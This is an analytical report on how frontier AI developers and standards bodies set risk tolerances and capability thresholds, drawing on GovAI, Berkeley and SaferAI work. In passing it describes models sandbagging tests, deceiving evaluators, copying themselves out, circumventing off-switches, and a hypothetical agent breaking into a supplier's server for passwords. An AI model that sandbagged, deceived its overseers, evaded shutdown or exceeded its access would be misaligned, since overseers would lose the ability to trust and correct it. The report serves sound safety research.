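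Many businesses like that the framework sets no risk tolerance. In their February 2026 letter to Commerce officials, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations called the framework "robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based", as ABA Banking Journal reports. They also said it provides a "common language" and works across jurisdictions in the United States and abroad. A bank in Ohio and its software supplier in Ireland can therefore discuss a fraud-detection model in the same terms while accepting different amounts of risk, which would be harder if the United States set a single tolerance.

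This is a good argument for banks, whose supervisors already limit many of the risks they can take. It is weaker for frontier developers, who have no equivalent supervisor with a numerical limit on mass-casualty risk. None of the passages ABA Banking Journal quotes from the letter concerns that kind of harm.

Standards bodies would also find it hard to agree on a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits, across industries and jurisdictions, on the yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The loosest was a British limit of 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest was a Swiss limit of 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The hazards differ, which may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 100,000 between two rich European countries suggests that an ISO draft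 with a number in it would struggle to get the required approval of 75% of voting members.

The members of ISO committees are not elected, which raises the question of whether they could legitimately set a risk tolerance. Deciding how many deaths are tolerable means putting a value on a human life, deciding how much future generations count and choosing how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to do this.

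### The people who bear the risk

If a committee of delegates from many countries lacks the legitimacy to choose the limit, a company lacks it even more. ISO/IEC 42001 gives the choice to the company's management, and the company earns revenue if it releases the model. The people who would die in an attack have no say in the decision and probably don't know it was made.

IEC 31010, a catalogue of methods for assessing risk, includes "risk bearing capacity", which Ziosi and colleagues describe as how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A developer with $200 billion in the bank has a larger capacity than one with $2 billion. This is a sensible way to decide how much to borrow, but it would let the richer company run a bigger risk with other people's lives. A better method for safety, also in the catalogue, is to reduce risk until it is "as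 low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that setting tolerances "cannot be left to industry actors alone", partly because damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic elsewhere. They also cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. That majority may be thin, and expertise in AI gives nobody a special right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

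Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk. It therefore decides how much risk to tolerate even if the standard it follows doesn't set a number. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, releases its model when its experts put the chance of a biological attack at 1 in 500 a year, its tolerance is at least 1 in 500.

At least one company, xAI, has tried to state its risk tolerance as a number. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, covered five developers in its July 2025 scorecard, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*. On setting a risk tolerance, Google DeepMind scored 3%, Anthropic 7%, OpenAI 16%, Meta 24% and xAI 57%. Only xAI received any credit for a fully numerical tolerance, and it got half marks. All five scored zero for the process they used to set a tolerance.

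xAI's number did not come with better analysis. Its overall score for risk analysis and evaluation was 31%, behind Meta's 36% and OpenAI's 34%.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation, the regulator sets the risk tolerance. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has set a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The limit applies to how often these failures happen, rather than to deaths per year.

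Suppose an airline's fleet flies 2 million hours a year. At the limit, the yearly chance of such a failure somewhere in the fleet would be 2 million ÷ 1 billion, or 1 in 500. Tarn's experts gave the biological attack the same chance. But the failure would destroy one aircraft and kill perhaps 300 people, while the attack would kill 50,000.

The FAA's number also covers failures, not sabotage. Raman and colleagues report that the FAA tries to prevent misuse mainly through access control, personnel screening and protection against unauthorised activities. Aviation therefore offers a precedent for a numerical limit on accidents, but a much weaker one for a limit on severe misuse.

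Koessler and colleagues cite two thresholds from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation for a member of the public's risk of death per plant-year (one year of one plant's operation). A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, under the ALARP approach, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

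A limit on each person's risk can miss a catastrophe. If an engineered pandemic had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the UK's "unacceptable" level. So it matters that many regulators also set "societal" limits, which cover the death of many people in a single event. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances, for example, treats more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. Tarn's attack is twenty times as likely as that limit allows and would kill fifty times as many people.

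Koessler and colleagues found that regulators chose these numbers in three ways, rather than deriving them from first principles. Some looked at the risks people already accept, for example when they drive. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use 1 in 1,000,000 a year for one person's risk of death. A few compared costs and benefits. Shipping regulators, for example, calculated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific advance may benefit many people without earning the developer much.

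A limit also has to specify which risks it covers and over what period. The US space industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A limit on AI-assisted biological attacks alone should likewise be stricter than a limit on all catastrophic risk from a model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months would fit a company's business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

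### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these limit harm itself, and capability thresholds in practice. They recommend a procedure that uses both:

1. The developer, or preferably a regulator, sets a risk threshold.
2. The developer builds a risk model, which sets out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
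3. The developer uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, given the planned safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

The developer then makes most decisions by testing the model against the capability threshold. Capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates and quicker to repeat.

The risk threshold is still useful indirectly, because it gives Tarn a reason to choose a 10-point limit over a 20-point one. It also lets a developer compare hazards such as cyber attacks and pathogens in the same unit, deaths per year. And a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for managers to see a finished model's risk and then decide that it is acceptable.

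Koessler and colleagues do not want either kind of threshold to decide matters automatically, because the estimates are too poor. They suggest that when a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. It might also have to run further tests with outside evaluators. This seems a reasonable compromise. A standard could adopt it without containing any number, by requiring the developer to name in advance its limit and the person outside the product team who must be told of a breach.

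### How one unknown can move the limit

As an invented example, suppose a government decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk of a cyber attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Without the model, 10 groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the existing risk is 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

The limit lets the model add the same amount of risk again. Divided among 10 attempts, that is an extra 1 in 100,000 for each, so the model may at most double a group's chance of success, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000.

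Now suppose there are 100 attempts a year. The permitted addition is still 1 in 10,000, but each attempt's share is only 1 in 1,000,000. A group's chance may therefore rise by 10%, from 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000.

Tarn turns this into a capability threshold. It asks security students to break into a practice network, and 20% of them succeed without the model. Tarn assumes a real attacker's chance of success would rise in the same proportion as the students' success rate.

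| Attempts a year | Risk before release | Largest permitted rise in the chance of success | Highest permitted success rate in Tarn's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 20.2% |

If 30% of students succeed with the model, Tarn can release it under the same government limit when there are 10 attempts a year but not when there are 100. If 60% succeed, the model fails on every row, so Tarn doesn't need to know how many attempts there are. Uncertainty about attackers can therefore change the release decision for some models but not for others.

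The stricter thresholds are also very hard to test. With 20 students in each group, the difference between a 20% and a 22% success rate is less than half a student, so Tarn would need a far larger experiment to detect it.

A developer has little information about how many groups are planning attacks. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know about their models' abilities and use, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors. A government that set a risk limit could therefore help developers apply it by estimating the number of attempted attacks. Without that estimate, a cautious developer would have to assume the highest plausible number.

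The model could also increase the number of attempts. If easy access to help leads 10 more groups to try, each with the same 1 in 100,000 chance, the added risk is again 1 in 10,000, which uses up the whole allowance. Tarn's student test would show no change.

The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues want added risk expressed in absolute terms. A 10% rise with 100 attempts adds as much risk as a doubling with 10 attempts. In their own example, raising deaths from heart attacks by 5% would be far worse than raising deaths from shark attacks by 5%.

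### Berkeley's proposed thresholds

Raman and colleagues go further than Koessler and colleagues and propose actual thresholds. They argue for "good, not perfect" ones that err on the side of safety, because the data will be scarce for a long time. Their eight categories include discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption as well as catastrophic risks. These four are the closest to the subject here:

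| Category | A threshold that Raman and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The model is substantially more useful for malicious use than sources such as the internet and scientific literature |
| Cyber operations | The model has enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Model autonomy | The model can replicate itself or copy itself out of the developer's systems |
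| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |

Autonomy and deception are the most valuable entries because they bear on loss of control, which the Generative AI Profile leaves out of its list of risks. Neither requires an estimate of the number of attackers.

The paper also gives practical advice on margins of safety. For models whose weights anyone can download, the threshold might be set halfway to the level of a human expert, since the developer cannot withdraw such a model later. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers can get past nearly all of them. Under that rule, Tarn would have had to judge its biology model as if it had no filter, and the red team did make the filter nearly useless in an afternoon. If the range of uncertainty around a test result overlaps the threshold, the developer should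 collect more data. The difference between 6 students out of 20 and 4 out of 20 could easily be chance, so Tarn would have to recruit more students before it could claim to be under a 40% limit.

The proposals contain almost no numbers, however. Raman and colleagues illustrate a complete threshold with letters in place of figures, as in a "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". They say they do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes, and offer a template for governments and developers to fill in. How strict a threshold is therefore depends largely on the meaning of "substantially". They define a substantial increase as something greater than a detectable one, and say a 10% rise on a single measure, such as accuracy, could be detectable without being significant. In the cyber example with 100 attempts a year, a 10% rise in the chance of success would use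 up the whole limit.

They also don't consistently apply their own margin. They say the autonomy threshold should come several levels before a model can replicate itself, but their table sets it at self-replication. A developer that followed the table would respond only when a model could already replicate itself, with no margin left.

The Berkeley and GovAI papers differ on how to treat benefits. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues treat benefits as a main consideration in setting the limit, and would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if the capabilities concerned are valuable enough. The Berkeley position is safer once a limit exists, because a developer can nearly always find a benefit to cite. But whoever sets the limit has to weigh benefits, or the answer would be to build no frontier models. The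 Berkeley centre has carried its work on thresholds into a profile for general-purpose AI, and the EU's code of practice for such models also requires a margin of safety.

### Weak probabilities

Nobody can yet estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, because there is little data from past incidents and researchers don't understand well how models work or why they fail. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. Raman and colleagues agree, and warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range of plausible values and give no clear threshold.

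Comparisons with aviation can also make AI look better than it should. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It notes that in mature fields the worst case is far smaller than extinction, and the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which a wing in a wind tunnel cannot do, and the estimate of its risk would then be too low just when the model was most dangerous.

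A limit also gives a company a reason to choose optimistic numbers, as Tarn would by assuming 10 attempts a year instead of 100. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing the estimate into parts. For a biological attack, different people would judge how much the model helps with each step, from conceiving the attack to acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. This makes it harder for any one assessor to manipulate the total.

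These are strong objections to letting one calculated number decide whether a model is released, but weaker objections to having a number at all. A developer that promises to avoid "severe" risk relies on the same guesses about attackers, but nobody can see them. With a number, critics can at least ask why Tarn assumed 10 attempts.

### Capability and harm

Capability thresholds avoid most of the guesswork, but only because they leave out attackers and society's defences, as Tarn's biology test did. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting these thresholds mostly consider whether a model could contribute to large-scale harm, not how likely that is.

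A capability threshold can be too strict as well as too lax. It may, for example, block a model that can explain CBRN weapons to novices who have no chance of getting the materials. Raman and colleagues concede that this risk might be tolerable, but they would still set the threshold conservatively until someone can reliably estimate novices' chance of getting the materials. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to want good risk estimates, which could justify releasing models that a rule based only on capability would hold back.

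A threshold may also be too lax, because attackers can combine models. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of open-source models outperformed single fine-tuned models on various tasks. Tarn's model could pass its own test and still supply the missing part of a more dangerous system.

### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

The cyber example limits the risk that a model adds, so the result depends on the baseline chosen. Koessler and colleagues think that measuring added risk is usually right for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyber attacks. When AI creates the danger, as with a system that escapes human control, the earlier risk is effectively zero and the total risk is what matters.

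*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI brief, found that as of October 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon indicated in their frameworks that they considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency", and the company broadened the provision in October 2024.

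The reasoning has some merit. If a rival has already released an unguarded model that doubles an attacker's chance of success, the attacker can use that one, so strict filters on Tarn's equally capable model protect hardly anybody. The filters may also drive away Tarn's customers.

But Tarn would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Tarn may also be unable to see the rival's safeguards. Some risks grow with the number of users, so a second unguarded model adds to them. Attackers might also do more with two slightly different models than with either alone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator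 to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Repeated comparisons can also make a limit ineffective, as they did with Tarn's four successive models. If five developers each add 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk left by the one before, each complies with the government's rule, but together they add 5 in 10,000 a year. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same pattern and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they use a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that treats heightened marginal risk as one reason to cover a danger in a framework, has warned of "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues.

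The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the complaint more bluntly, attacking the concept as a way to justify unacceptable risk-taking. One commenter estimated that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disputed this with the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and it would be 96% without one of the developers. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds about 3 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total, to a near-certain catastrophe, so the corrected arithmetic strengthens the case against marginal risk.

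A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing models with sources such as the internet and scientific literature, and they call it a "slippery slope" to judge each new open-weight release against the last one. People who still work without AI are hard to find now that search engines include it. Tarn could reuse the results from its original web-search group for later models, as long as later participants had similar training and did the same task.

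## What does UC Berkeley's profile for general-purpose AI add?

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which also published the thresholds that Raman and colleagues proposed, publishes a profile that adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to general-purpose models. A developer that followed it would test for dangerous capabilities, consider loss of control and set limits before deciding whether to go ahead. The profile is voluntary, and the developer would choose those limits itself.

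### From a proposal to a profile

The profile grew out of the 2022 paper *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, written while NIST was still drafting its framework. Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk, so they drafted some themselves.

The team offered NIST only guidance that was clear, cheap enough to follow, compatible with existing standards, possible to check or at least document, and likely to stay usable for ten years. Four topics qualified: identifying possible misuses, accounting for catastrophic risk in assessments, protecting human rights, and reporting risks and incidents. The team listed harder topics for later, including a profile for general-purpose AI.

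One of their proposals was a scale for rating how bad an impact could be. They took it almost unchanged from NIST's guide to assessing information-security risks and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. This was a sensible approach because NIST had already accepted most of the text.

Their guess about NIST proved largely right. The framework NIST released in January 2023 addresses catastrophic risks only with its brief advice to stop when they are present. The Berkeley team published version 1.0 of its profile in November 2023, eight months before NIST released the Generative AI Profile.

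Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, from CITRIS, a University of California institute that contributed to the work, calls it the first annual update. The centre does not appear to have published a second by October 2026.

### How it is built

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's four functions and goes through the subcategories in order. Each entry gives NIST's wording, then extra guidance for general-purpose models, then further reading. The guidance combines the team's own advice with actions selected from NIST's Playbook and Generative AI Profile. The team left NIST's guidance unchanged where it had nothing to add, as with Map 1.4 on business value.

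"Should" marks a recommendation and "can" marks a possibility, much as in ISO documents. The profile has no equivalent of ISO's "shall".

A developer can use the profile with NIST's framework or with ISO/IEC 23894, and a companion document matches the profile's guidance to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894. The public text of ISO/IEC 23894 names no dangerous capabilities, so a developer that follows it could keep its existing process and use the profile to cover them.

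The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models. Barrett and colleagues include research projects and models used only by the developer's own staff, since anybody with access to such a model could misuse it. This scope is broader than that of NIST's condition on remaining risk, which applies to systems a developer is about to deploy. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model needs only a few parts of the profile, and a maker of small, single-purpose systems needs none.

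### The minimum steps

NIST lets organisations choose which subcategories to apply. Barrett and colleagues instead name nine steps as the "baseline or minimum expectations" for anyone using the profile:

1. Check the other eight steps when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risk work that your organisation is best placed to do (Govern 2.1).
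3. Set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
4. Identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, such as help with CBRN weapons or cyber attacks (Map 1.1).
5. Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1).
6. Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
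8. Apply safeguards throughout the model's life (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
9. Report risk factors to people inside and outside the company (Govern 4.2).

The nine steps in Berkeley's minimum draw on 11 of NIST's 72 subcategories. NIST lets developers leave out the subcategory on risk tolerance, but a developer that did so would not meet Berkeley's minimum.

The second step matters because many organizations use or build on the same general-purpose model. Suppose a hospital builds a note-taking tool on the model made by Tarn, the hypothetical developer. The hospital cannot run a biology experiment with 40 graduates, and it has no access to the model before Tarn adds safeguards. Tarn has the means and the access, so it is responsible for running the experiment.

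### Map 1.5, side by side

The additions that bear most directly on limits are those to Map 1.5, the subcategory on risk tolerance.

| | NIST's Map 1.5 | Berkeley's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." | Set policies on unacceptable-risk thresholds, for development as well as deployment |
| Whose view of risk counts | The organisation's | The organisation's, plus broadly recognised views of what is unacceptable for users, affected communities and society |
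| Catastrophic risk | No mention | Thresholds should prevent it; NIST's advice to stop appears in full |
| Margin of safety | No mention | Consider one, especially for frontier models |
| Numerical limit | None | None |

Repeating NIST's advice to stop is useful because a compliance team would now see it at Map 1.5 and again at Manage 1.1, where managers decide whether to proceed.

The profile also quotes the Generative AI Profile's version of the advice, which replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur". This wording is even looser, because large-scale risks could occur with almost any frontier model.

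Tarn's scoring grid rated a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack as acceptable. Under Berkeley's added guidance, Tarn should also consider what society regards as unacceptable. Somebody at the meeting could then point out that this chance is twenty times the British limit for transporting dangerous substances.

But Barrett and colleagues define the risks that thresholds should prevent as those with a "substantial probability" of inadequately mitigated harm. Tarn's head of product could reply that a 1 in 500 chance of an attack each year is not substantial, because it leaves a 99.8% chance that no attack happens. Nothing in the profile would settle the argument.

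The margin of safety is a buffer between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. Suppose Tarn sets its threshold at a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack and asks five experts to estimate that chance for its next model. Their middle estimate is 1 in 2,000, and the highest is 1 in 800. Tarn would release the model if it went by the middle estimate, but not if it went by the worst plausible case, because 1 in 800 is over the threshold. With a twofold margin of safety, the highest estimate would have to be below 1 in 2,000.

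This is stricter, at least when the experts disagree widely, than multiplying the developer's best estimate by a safety factor, as in the earlier example based on NIST's draft misuse guidelines. But Barrett and colleagues advise developers only to "consider" a margin, and they don't suggest a size.

UC Berkeley's profile for general-purpose AI illustrates a threshold for loss of control. A developer could decide not to build or deploy agents that are capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm, for example through advanced deception, if there is also a substantial chance that the agents will not follow human intentions, in ways nobody can yet adequately prevent or detect. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework have nothing comparable.

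The second condition is hard to apply without a number. If Tarn's agent breaks its limits in 1 of 200 test runs, Tarn might call that a small chance. But if customers then run the agent 10,000 times a month, Tarn should expect about 50 such incidents a month.

### Recognising a catastrophic risk

Barrett and colleagues expand Map 5.1, the subcategory on the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, with a list of features that could make a model's impact severe or catastrophic. The list covers potential use in biological or cyber weapons, the ability to manipulate or deceive people, the model's ability to improve its own capabilities, and long-term planning by agents that could give them reasons to undermine human control.

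Version 1.1 gives more attention to situational awareness and sandbagging, two features that make the others harder to detect. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Either could make a developer's evidence wrong. For example, a 20% success rate in Tarn's biology test would understate the model's ability if the model had been sandbagging.

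The list also includes correlated bias, damage to democratic institutions and disruption of the labour market. These are serious, but the list doesn't rank them against pathogens, so a company could spend most of its effort on the easier risks. Barrett and colleagues say they may add a scoring system in a future version.

UC Berkeley's profile for general-purpose AI advises developers to weigh how large a harm could be as well as how likely it is, and to consider estimating how many people it could kill. Such an estimate would have exposed the flaw in Tarn's grid, which ranked a billing fault above a mass-casualty attack.

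### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Under NIST's Measure 1.1, organisations select ways to measure risks, starting with the most significant, and document any risks they will not or cannot measure. A developer could satisfy the measure by recording that biological misuse is too hard to measure.

Barrett and colleagues advise against ignoring a risk for that reason, especially one that could be catastrophic. They list what red teams should look for in a frontier model, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber attacks, control of physical systems, and self-replication. Several leading developers promised the White House in 2023 that they would test for these.

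The guidance covers how to test as well as what to test:

- Red teams should examine an early version of the model, before the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and then the final version.
- If the developer plans to let people download the model's weights, testers should check whether further training by an outsider removes the safeguards.
- Independent testers should take part where appropriate, with enough time, information and access.

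The profile quotes Anthropic's advice that experts need to spend more than 100 hours in total probing a model in one subject. Tarn's red team got past the filter in an afternoon. If four people worked for four hours, their 16 hours were enough to show that the filter was weak, but would have been far too few to show that it was strong if they had failed to break it.

The profile recommends that developers increase the computing power they use for frontier models in steps, for example by at most tripling it each time, and test the model after every step. Reaching 100 times the previous computing power would take five steps, since four would reach only 81 times. Each step gives the developer a chance to find a new capability while it is still weak. The threefold limit is only an example, but it is a rare number for training, and an outsider could check whether a developer had kept to it.

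### Deciding whether to proceed

Manage 1.1 covers the decision on whether to proceed, but NIST lists no grounds for refusing. The Berkeley profile connects this decision to its other sections. It recommends that before each major stage or investment, managers ask whether the developer has given the model the wrong objective, whether the model crosses an unacceptable-risk threshold, and whether it could lead to catastrophe. An action borrowed from NIST's Playbook goes further and calls on the developer to identify the level of risk above which it will not deploy a system or will withdraw it early.

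The profile's most specific release advice concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer can't switch off the copies. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that the developer of an advanced model keep control of it when first offering it, wait to see whether substantial harms emerge, and publish the weights only after reaching "a sufficient level of confidence" in its management of the risks.

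This would suit a cyber model whose flaws show up quickly in use. It works less well for biological weapons because an attack might take years to prepare, so six months without an incident would prove very little.

The profile's advice on shutting models down is also stronger than NIST's. It recommends that developers consider emergency shutdown procedures, including a direct line to the data centre operator, who could then cut off the hardware at once. A footnote adds that advanced systems may need special methods to prevent them from circumventing an off-switch. The footnote alerts developers to this hard case of loss of control but does not explain how to solve it.

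### Trying the profile on existing models

The Berkeley team has tested whether its guidance can be applied to real models. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, a Tech Policy Press article by members of the team, describes a test on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The team ran another test on newer models for version 1.1 and published it separately.

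These tests were retrospective, because the four developers had finished their models before the first version of the profile came out. The tests could show whether the guidance was usable and how far existing practice already matched it, but not whether following the profile makes a model safer.

Outsiders also have an incomplete view of a developer's work. For example, Barrett and colleagues could see that Elon Musk's company xAI had offered its Grok-1 model to users before releasing the weights, as they recommend. But they did not know what safety tests xAI had run in between, or whether those tests matched their guidance.

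Most of the nine steps are also hard to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on its model, but not whether it has a strict internal threshold that it never made public, or whether its managers ignored a public one. A company may therefore get a poor rating because it is secretive rather than careless, or a good one because its report is well written.

### Evidence of use

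There is little public evidence that frontier developers follow the profile, and no leading developer appears to have announced that it does. If a company's practices resemble the profile, that is weak evidence of adoption, because the profile's guidance is partly based on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Hugging Face and others were already doing. Developers also commented on drafts, which shows interest but not adoption.

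The 2022 paper has a note for readers referred to it for help with Map 1.1 or Map 5.1, which suggests that it has served as reference material for users of NIST's framework, though not that any frontier developer used it. The paper also argues that courts and insurers may treat use of NIST's guidance as evidence of due care. The profile would probably count for less in a lawsuit, because a university document carries less authority than a government one.

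The profile may have its greatest influence through other documents. Barrett and colleagues hope that regulators will draw on it when they write binding rules, and they have mapped it to the EU AI Act, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and ISO/IEC 23894. Drafters of a formal standard could quickly adopt its list of dangerous capabilities, since much of the work of turning research into instructions is done.

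### The profile for AI agents

Version 1.1 identifies dangers from agents but offers limited advice on handling them. It recommends isolating agents with hazardous capabilities and restricting their internet access. In January 2025, the team judged the technology too new for much practical guidance beyond that, quoting as evidence Anthropic's warning that Claude's ability to operate a computer was still experimental and error-prone.

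In February 2026 the centre published a separate 67-page document, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. Five of its six authors had worked on version 1.1, according to the author list in PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The new profile addresses systems that make decisions independently and can set their own sub-goals. According to PPC Land, it is based on the view that guidance centred on the model cannot adequately cover such systems.

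A test of the model's knowledge would not have revealed that Tarn's agent would break into a supplier's server to look for passwords, because the danger came from the combination of the goal, the tools and the network connection. *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, Bay Area Science's notice for the launch event, describes the aim as examining the risks unique to agents and ways to assess, manage and reduce them.

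Berkeley published its profile eight months before NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their practices on control incidents. The profile covers risk management more generally, and the agencies' practices complement it by concentrating on preparing for and responding to incidents.

### The four tests

| Test | Berkeley profile, version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Names the catastrophic risk? | Yes, for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control |
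| Requires an assessment of it? | No, but includes assessment and red-teaming in its minimum steps |
| Sets a limit, or requires the developer to set one? | No; advises the developer to set thresholds and describes them only in words |
| Ties crossing the limit to an action? | No requirement; advises the developer not to develop or deploy |

The two middle rows are the most debatable. A developer that claims to apply the profile has accepted its minimum steps, so it would mislead customers if it skipped the assessment or set no threshold. In that sense the steps work like requirements. But no organization certifies developers against the profile, and a false claim might never be discovered.

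A developer that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could partly fix this by writing the nine steps into its own release requirements. An auditor could then record a nonconformity if the developer skipped a step, but not if its threshold was lax.

The profile's age is another limitation. The examples of frontier models in version 1.1 date from August 2024, and the team finished it before the EU had a code of practice for general-purpose models. Barrett and colleagues expected best practice to change substantially and planned regular updates. The advice on thresholds and release has aged well because it is general, but the recommended tests are probably too easy for 2026 models.

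Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two donors that support work on catastrophic AI risk, funded the profile. Their funding may have influenced which risks the team emphasised, but readers can compare every addition with NIST's original text.

Members of the Berkeley team do not think a voluntary document is enough. In their Tech Policy Press article, they called for standards that include evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal duty on developers to follow those standards, and regulators with the power and money to enforce them. A regulator enforcing the present text would have to decide whether a 1 in 500 yearly chance of 50,000 deaths is "substantial".

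## What else is being written to fill the gap?

UC Berkeley's profile leaves each developer to decide when the chance of a catastrophe is "substantial". SaferAI, the organisation that scored twelve companies' frameworks, has proposed a way to replace such words with numbers, and two Chinese organisations have drafted a framework with fixed warning lines. Neither proposal is a formal standard, so no auditor can certify a developer against it. The bodies that write formal standards have started work on generative and frontier AI, but they are slow, and AI developers supply many of the drafters.

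### From a risk tolerance to a test score

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and four colleagues, starts with a risk tolerance. Its preferred form is a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year. If the harm is hard to quantify, the developer can describe it in words and put a number only on its probability. The paper's example is a limit of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This illustrates the form of a limit, but would be very lax as an actual one, because a 10% yearly chance adds up to about 65% over ten years.

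A developer can't directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator signals danger and is usually the model's score on a capability test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The developer sets thresholds for these in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain strength.

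The paper gives a fictional example in which the risk indicator is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A developer whose model reached that score would have to maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper has damages "below $500M", evidently a slip for "above".) The security level concerns how hard the model is to steal, so it would not stop a paying customer from using the model for an attack. For customers, the paper suggests other control indicators, such as the number of conversations each month in which a user gets past the model's safeguards.

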